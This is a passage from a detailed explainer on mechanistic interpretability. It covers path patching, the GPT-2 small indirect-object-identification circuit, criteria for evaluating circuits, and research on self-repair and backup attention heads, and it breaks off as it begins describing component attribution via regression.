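*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes and used it to test an explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head raises the logit of "athan". In the standard explanation, an earlier head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". The induction head's key at "athan" includes this information and matches its query at the second "N", so the head attends to "athan" and copies it.

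Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each part of this explanation in a two-layer model with two induction heads and no MLPs. They kept the routes the explanation requires, fed unrelated text into the others, and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. On their scale, 100% means the loss stayed the same on every token, and 0% means the explanation did no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

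| Routes tested | Simplest explanation | Adding first-layer heads' information about the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Into the values | 64% | 86% |
| Into the queries | 49% | 73% |
| Into the keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The addition barely helped with the keys, which suggested that the heads were using tokens further back. Allowing them to match several recent tokens instead of one raised the combined score to 55%. It rose to 74% when the researchers also allowed for one head's tendency to copy tokens that often recur, regardless of what came before them. Testing the two heads as wholes would have shown that they mattered, but not which part of the explanation was incomplete.

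Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one in which component A affects the output only through component B, and another in which A affects the output directly while B amplifies or reduces the signal. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

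### Measuring the change in output

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring effects by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the IOI task. In the counterfactual run, where "Mary" has replaced the second "John", the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head can lower that probability by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of about 0.027. One of the harmful heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and they missed both heads. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and they found both heads in each experiment when they used it.

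However, the logit difference can give false positives. The wrong answer usually has a high logit in a counterfactual run, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that logit, which raises the logit difference. In the example with logit differences of 3.5 and −3.5, a patch that destroyed all information about the names would bring the difference to about 0 and score 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour.

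Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution after an intervention with the one from the clean run. If p(t) is the clean probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the intervention, the divergence is the sum of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)) over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It suits questions about the model's output as a whole, but it also reflects changes irrelevant to the choice between "Mary" and "John", such as a general rise in the probability of names. Using KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda detected both harmful heads when they swapped the repeated name, but neither when they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones.

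If an intervention raises the loss on some prompts and lowers it on others, the average change may be near zero even though the model behaves quite differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore usually measured the size of the change on each prompt before averaging. Cancellation is sometimes useful for removing an unwanted effect. For example, a model asked which of two animals is bigger may simply favour the more common word. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels that preference and leaves the effect of its knowledge about animals.

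### How the counterfactual prompt sets the question

Patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of either of two heads lowered the probability of a number from 88% to about 83%. Replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number left the probability at 88%. The heads seem to help recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is true of both prompts. The swap therefore correctly excludes them when a researcher wants to know how the model uses the number's *value*.

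The same choice arises with IOI prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and used the logit difference, they found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three that copy a name into the answer. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they found all three copying heads and both harmful heads, but none of the steering heads. They probably missed the steering heads because restoring one directs attention to the right position, but "Mary" is no longer there to copy.

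Wang and colleagues used counterfactual prompts to find out what information the four steering heads supply. They kept the original prompt, replaced only these heads' outputs with their outputs on a counterfactual prompt, and measured the logit difference between the original names.

| Names in the prompt that supplied the outputs | What differs from the original | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
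| Mary and John … John | Nothing | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The repeated name is unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | The repeated name is now "Mary" | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | The repeated name now comes first | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | The repeated name is unrelated and comes first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | The repeated name is now "Mary" and comes first | −3.16 |

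Inserting unrelated names in the same pattern shows that the heads' effect depends rather little on the identity of the repeated name. Swapping the order of the first two names, which tests the effect of position, is enough to make the model favour "John". Changing only the last name to "Mary" alters both position and identity and has the largest effect. Wang and colleagues found that the six results are close to a sum of two contributions, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity, each of which changes sign when the information is reversed. The last prompt in the table would by itself show that the four heads matter, but not that they mainly convey where the repeated name first appeared.

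## How does GPT-2 small pick the indirect object?

The four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name are one stage of a longer mechanism. Wang and colleagues traced it backward from the logits, looking at each stage for the earlier heads whose output the later ones use. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes (the conference abstract gives 28, but the full paper lists 26). They summarise what the heads do in three steps: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name.

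### The prompts

The prompts come from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to [A]", where [A] is the indirect object (IO) and [B] is the subject (S). Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the IO can come first or second. Wang and colleagues filled the templates at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every filler is a single token, which keeps positions aligned across prompts from the same template.

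In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object (IO) is "Mary", S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and END is the final "to". The experiments use the model's mean logit difference on such prompts, 3.56, as their baseline.

The averages for mean ablation and the replacement activations for path patching both come from reference prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The experiments ablate or patch only attention heads, leaving the MLPs, normalisation layers and embeddings in place.

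Researchers label each head by its layer and its position in that layer, counting both from zero. So head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers.

### Heads that copy a name into the answer

Wang and colleagues first tested the path from each head's output at END to the logits. They replaced the activation on that path with the one from the reference prompt and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference.

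The three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on the IO on average. This suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. Over 500 prompts, a head's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its output pointed towards that name's logit, whether the name was the subject or the IO. The heads therefore seem to copy a name without computing whether it is the right one, and something else determines where they attend.

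Another test measures whether the heads copy names in general, since a correlation on IOI prompts doesn't show this. It takes the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP, applies the head's fixed transformation as if the head attended only to that position, and converts the result into logits. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the original name's logit is among the five highest. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

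Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the IO, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of their transformation flipped, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later gave a more specific explanation of head 10.7. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the context, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict another "love". Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything except its negative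 effect on the logits of words it attends to, and kept that effect only for the 5% of words in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution.

In the IOI task, the Name Movers raise the logit of "Mary". Because "Mary" is in the context, the copy suppression head then lowers that logit. The head's negative contribution is therefore a reaction to the Name Movers, not separate evidence for "John".

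### Heads that tell the Name Movers where to look

Wang and colleagues next looked for the earlier heads that influence the Name Movers. They set aside the Name Movers' values, because these heads evidently copy what is at the position they attend to. They also set aside the keys at the IO, because "Mary" comes before the second "John", so those keys can't reflect the repetition. That left the query, which the Name Movers compute at END, where it can draw on the whole prompt.

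Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries. Patching the path from head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the logit difference significantly. Patching all four at once shifted the Name Movers' attention from the IO towards S1, so Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition Heads.

On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John". They pass on two kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal (avoid the name "John") and the position signal (avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared). The position signal is stronger. When both signals are reversed, the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy the wrong name. Together, the two signals account for all of the extra attention that the Name Movers give to IO over S1 on average.

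Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2, but had little direct evidence for this. They could rule out absolute position, because adding text to the start of the prompts that supplied the S-Inhibition outputs moved every name but hardly changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* by using a sparse autoencoder to decompose the output of attention layer 5, which feeds the S-Inhibition Heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. When they ablated the features one at a time, three had a notable effect on the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated token and distinguish whether its earlier occurrence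 came before or after the word "and".

All 15 templates join the first two names with "and", so the original prompts could not distinguish this explanation from one based on the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues tested this explanation without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% means the logit difference was unaffected, and 0% means it fell as far as it did when they set the outputs to zero.

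One set of altered prompts changed all the names, added text at the start and added more text between S1 and S2. It kept only whether the repeated name followed "and", and 93% of the logit difference remained. Another set only replaced "and" with "alongside", and just 43% remained. The first result is strong evidence that the heads don't rely on the distance between S1 and S2. The 43% suggests that they still extract some information when "and" is missing.

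Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined how the model's weights carry the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to Name Mover 9.9, which the original study had left open. The matrix a head uses to transform what it copies can be written as a sum of 64 simpler matrices, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. They calculated how strongly each simpler matrix's output would feed into 9.9's attention. One or two of the 64 stood out in each S-Inhibition Head. In head 8.6, one component scored five standard deviations above the average.

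They then deleted single components from the weights and measured 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Deleting a head's highest-scoring component generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although deleting the one in 7.3 had little effect by itself. They also replaced a head's output with a vector along the component's direction and varied its length and sign. At one extreme, 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second, whichever name was the right answer. The inserted vector came from the weights, not the prompt, so it contained nothing about "Mary" or "John". A single number is apparently enough to control which of two positions a Name Mover avoids.

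### Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2 but signal where S1 is, so some earlier head must have brought information about S1 to S2. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from heads at S2 to the S-Inhibition Heads' values, which had the most influence, and found four heads for which this significantly lowered the logit difference.

Two heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second mention of the subject (S2) back to the first (S1). Wang and colleagues called them Duplicate Token Heads. The researchers tested whether these heads detect repetition outside IOI prompts by giving the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token.

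The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token *after* S1 ("went" in the example), as induction heads do. On the random sequences, both were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the earlier copy and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token, which is also expected of induction heads.

Induction heads depend on earlier heads that record the previous token. Wang and colleagues looked for these by patching paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at the token after S1. Two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a significant effect. On random sequences, no other heads in the model attended more strongly to the previous token, so the name Previous Token Heads fits them.

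In ordinary text, an induction head that attends to "went" would raise the logit of "went" as the next word. In this circuit, its output at S2 instead serves as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from prompts in which the repeated name first appeared in the other position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads in the same way. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of the drop. These heads are therefore the source of the position signal but not of the token signal. The S-Inhibition Heads may get the token signal by reading the name at S2, where they attend.

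The weight analysis in Merullo and colleagues' *Talking Heads* agrees with part of this account. Two components of Duplicate Token Head 3.0 feed into the S-Inhibition Heads far more than the rest. Adding or removing the signal these two components carry changes which name the Name Mover avoids.

Three more heads affect the *keys* of the S-Inhibition Heads, and so how much the S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues called 0.10 a "fuzzy" Duplicate Token Head and 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" Induction Heads, because they spread their attention over other tokens too. Head 5.8, for example, gives less than 0.1 of its attention to the token after S1, although only the token at the start of the prompt gets more. Head 0.10 did not detect repetition in the random sequences. On ordinary text, it attended mostly to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it also attended to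 the earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these three heads amplify the position signal, but the evidence for their function is weaker than for the other heads.

### Removing the Name Movers

Every class contained more than one head, so Wang and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers they had found, all at once, to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the ablation to break the behaviour.

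Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching to the logits with the three heads ablated. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed most of the logit difference. The Negative Name Movers also reduced the difference less, and head 10.7 began to increase it. The researchers chose eight heads that had effects above 2% and were not already in another class, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, caused this backup behaviour, but they did not test it.

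The eight backup heads behave differently from one another. Before the ablation, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like weak Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both names. Head 11.2 prefers S1 and copies the wrong name, while 9.7 attends to S2. The 2% threshold was arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads has little effect on the circuit's behaviour.

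This result also shows a limitation of the first round of path patching. That round measured each head's effect while the other heads kept their original outputs, so it gave little sign that the backup heads could perform the task.

### The circuit at work on one sentence

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | S1 | Record that the previous token was S |
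| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 | Signal that S is repeated, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | Token after S1 | Same as Duplicate Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from S |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raise the IO's logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lower the IO's logit |
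| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Largely replace the Name Movers when those are ablated |

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the mechanism works as follows:

1. At "went", the Previous Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record that it came just before.
2. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John". The Induction Heads use the record from step 1 to find "went". Both groups write to the stream that this name is a repeat, and that it first appeared after "and".
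3. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information. The stream at "to" now carries a signal to avoid "John" and to avoid the second of the two names.
4. The Name Movers compute their queries from that stream. Their queries match "Mary" better than the first "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. The Negative Name Movers also attend to "Mary" and take back part of the increase.

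Up to step 4, the heads in the main route pass along information about "John" but not "Mary". The model finds "Mary" by ruling out "John". The S-Inhibition Heads never need to attend to the first "John" because they receive a pointer to it. Wang and colleagues considered this use of pointers one of their more interesting findings.

### Three tests of a circuit

To test the explanation as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran the circuit with everything else ablated. Let M be the full model and C a circuit. C(X) is the output on prompt X when the heads outside C are replaced with their averages over the reference prompts, and f is the logit difference between IO and S. The circuit's performance is the average

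F(C) = E[f(C(X); X)]

over random IOI prompts. The ablation applies to each head at each token position separately. An S-Inhibition Head, for instance, keeps its real output at END but not elsewhere. The circuit contains only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. All the MLPs keep running, so this is a test of whether the chosen heads are enough when combined with the rest of the network.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

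|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. Comparing averages can hide differences on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later found that the circuit made the same choice as the model on nearly all the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

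A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. If neither works, the difference is 0. An analyst who finds only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 3 and F(M) = 3, which is perfect faithfulness. The omission becomes visible only when the analyst removes C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the model. The proposed circuit is then empty and scores 0, but the model still scores 3 because it has C₂.

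**Completeness** generalises this check. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should have about the same result in the circuit as in the model:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small,

where C \ K means C without K. In the example, choosing K = C₁ gives an incompleteness score of 3. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They chose sets at random, removed whole classes such as the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search that built up K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible.

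Random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Removing the same few heads from the circuit and the model therefore made them behave very differently, so heads outside the circuit must matter a great deal under those conditions. The sets contained four to seven heads from several classes. One consisted of a Negative Name Mover, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

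The last criterion prevents an analyst from achieving completeness by including every head in the model. **Minimality** requires that each head v in the circuit matters in at least some circumstances. There must be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a substantial difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large.

The extra set K is necessary because of redundancy. In the combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂, removing a head from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact. If C₂ is also removed (K = C₂), removing the same head destroys the behaviour, so the head belongs in the circuit.

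All 26 heads passed, but only because Wang and colleagues required a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Duplicate Token Head 0.1 had the largest score. With the other two Duplicate Token Heads removed, removing it lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change equal to 37% of the model's 3.56. At the other extreme, removing Backup Name Mover 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, even with K chosen to make the head matter. Several backup heads are included in the circuit on the basis of effects this small.

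The best circuit can depend on which of the three criteria is used. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller "naïve" circuit with 13 heads, which omits the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the naïve circuit is better by faithfulness alone. This is possibly because the omitted heads have opposing effects on the logit difference, so leaving them all out changes the average little.

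The naïve circuit did much worse on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, the model kept far more of its performance than the naïve circuit did. This is because the naïve circuit lacks the model's backup heads, which matter when the Name Movers are removed. The larger circuit did better under these removals, which the researchers had anticipated, but the worst removals found by the greedy search gave both circuits similarly high incompleteness scores.

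### Prompts designed to confuse the circuit

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the *right* name should cause mistakes. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the part the model has to complete. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the subject's name, so that "John" appeared three times and "Mary" once.

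| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | S preferred to IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause of the errors, so the result supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. It also shows that the three-step procedure is too simple. Discarding every repeated name would leave no name to output on these prompts, but the model still preferred the right name about 77% of the time.

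Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model handles these prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, which happens in neither the original prompts nor the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing anything about the circuit. The experiment is therefore only a modest demonstration that the analysis is useful. It is mainly valuable as a test, because it checked a prediction on prompts that were not used in the search.

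### What the account leaves out

The MLPs are the largest omission. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only attention moves information between token positions, but the heads depend on what the MLPs do at each position. Ablating the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP had little effect, but ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but Wang and colleagues don't explain what they contribute.

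The first MLP's importance may have little to do with choosing between names. When McDougall and colleagues analysed head 10.7, they treated the first MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding", the form in which later heads receive a token's identity. On that view, removing this output would damage almost any task, because later heads would no longer receive accurate information about which tokens are in the text.

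Wang and colleagues also did not analyse the effect of normalisation or fully explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2. The evidence for some of the named functions comes only from attention patterns and patching. For example, they ran out of time to check in the weights that the Duplicate Token Heads match identical tokens and copy positional information. They did not find out how the Induction Heads' output comes to serve as a pointer.

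In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, so the larger model may use a more complicated method than GPT-2 small.

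## How is responsibility shared when components act together or replace one another?

Suppose either of two attention heads, A and B, can raise the logit difference by 4 on its own, and the two together also raise it by 4. Removing one head changes nothing because the other is still there, but removing both lowers the logit difference by 4. An analyst who tests the heads one at a time would score each at 0 and miss the whole effect.

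The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides the joint effect between the heads. The heads are added one at a time, starting with neither, and a head's Shapley value is the average rise in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 4, and the other then adds nothing. Each head therefore has a Shapley value of (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the two values sum to the full effect.

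However, the Shapley values would be the same if the heads combined in quite different ways:

| How the heads combine | Gain with one head | Gain with both | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Each adds its own share | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Single removals give too little credit in the first case and too much in the last, where the two effects add up to 8. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they don't show whether the heads replace or depend on each other. Comparing single and joint removals does. Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of components, which is impossible to compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so an analyst would have to estimate them from a sample of subsets.

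In a real model, B might contribute little while A is working and more once A is removed. The backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit did this when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover heads.

### Self-repair in a model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused the backup behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

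They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it, but for most layers and prompts the drop was smaller.

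To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contributions of the later layers after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

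In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later layers' response was most closely related to the lost direct contribution at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit accounted for 92% of the variance. At that depth, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small. They suggest, but did not test, that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward a model for being robust to such failures.

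### Where the repair comes from

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

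Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens of text, as did later layers in other models. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, although no later attention or MLP layer could compensate for them. The cause is the final normalisation, whose changing divisor also makes direct logit attribution inexact. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, which scales up all the remaining contributions. If S is the divisor before the ablation, S′ is the divisor after it, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution, then the logit changes by

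(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A small change in the divisor can matter because it rescales the whole logit. For example, suppose a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 10. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets over a third of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its average, and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and treat it as only a rough indication. This rescaling is a reason to avoid zero ablation, or to hold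 the divisor fixed while ablating.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this repair anti-erasure, because the neuron no longer erases part of the head's effect.

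Researchers ablated a head in each of four models and examined the neurons in the last MLP layer. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation for the missing head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

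### Copy suppression and backup heads

Attention heads can also produce repair when they stop opposing a prediction, as the copy suppression head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the head's weights that it lowers the logits of words it attends to, and that it attends to words the model is predicting. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when attending to it. For 95.7%, the head's query matches the token better than any other when the residual stream predicts it.

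Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model hedge. Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They caution that this reduction may be a side effect.

In the IOI task, ablating the Name Movers leaves the two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after this ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The two heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 more strongly suppresses the prediction that 10.7 would have suppressed.

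The backup heads account for much of the rest. When the Name Movers copy a name, backup heads attend less to that name, whereas negative heads attend more to it and lower its logit. Without the Name Movers, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads react to the predicted name itself by removing the direction for "Mary" from the Name Movers' output before it reached the backup heads' queries. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must rely on something else in that output.

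*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difference in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from the prompt, were removed one after another, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response. The backup heads therefore seem to react to changes that reach them through other components.

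Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that backup heads exist because many components may correct errors that remain in the residual stream's draft of the answer. A head that could copy the name would then do so only if no earlier head had. In support, they found that backup heads began copying names when given the stream that the Name Movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover every component.

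### Do backups switch on, or do they stop opposing?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one, arguing that the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in proportion to its signal. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the model, so it can't distinguish this existing opposition from a backup that switches on. They varied the signal gradually to tell the two apart.

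They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between the one they take on a statement and the one they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They describe the setting by a number λ, which is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. If a later component responds in proportion, its contribution to the right answer is

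E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons and γ is the strength of the connection. With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, the component contributes −2 normally, 1 at the midpoint and 4 when the signal is reversed. It looks as though it has come to the rescue, but its rule never changed. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

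Of 81 later neurons and output directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

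This is good evidence that much apparent repair comes from opposition that exists before any ablation. But three of the ten IOI heads did not fit this explanation, and the responses levelled off when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal beyond its opposite value. They also chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found, possibly because swapping values between matched statements changes the length of the residual stream less than resampling a late head from unrelated text.

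The two explanations imply different things about responsibility. If a later neuron always cancels 70% of a head's output, the head's net contribution is small, and the ablation measures it correctly. If another head takes over after the ablation, the ablated head did produce the answer in the original run, and the small effect shows only that the model could have produced it without that head. McGrath and colleagues raise this issue about their own results and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help resolve it.

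*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads that take over by ranking components by how much more damage their removal does once the primary components are gone. In the opening example, removing B does 0 damage while A is present and 4 after A is removed, so the growth is 4. The growth is 0 if the heads' effects simply add, and −4 if both heads are needed. Growth agreed with separate measurements of repair in 11 of 12 held-out cases. Adding the components identified this way to a circuit also worked better than adding matched random ones in all eight models tested apart from GPT-2.

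### Fitting scores to many random ablations

Gong and colleagues' method requires a set of primary components to start from. Shah and colleagues instead sample combinations at random, in a method they call component attribution via regression (COAR). For each example, it works as follows:

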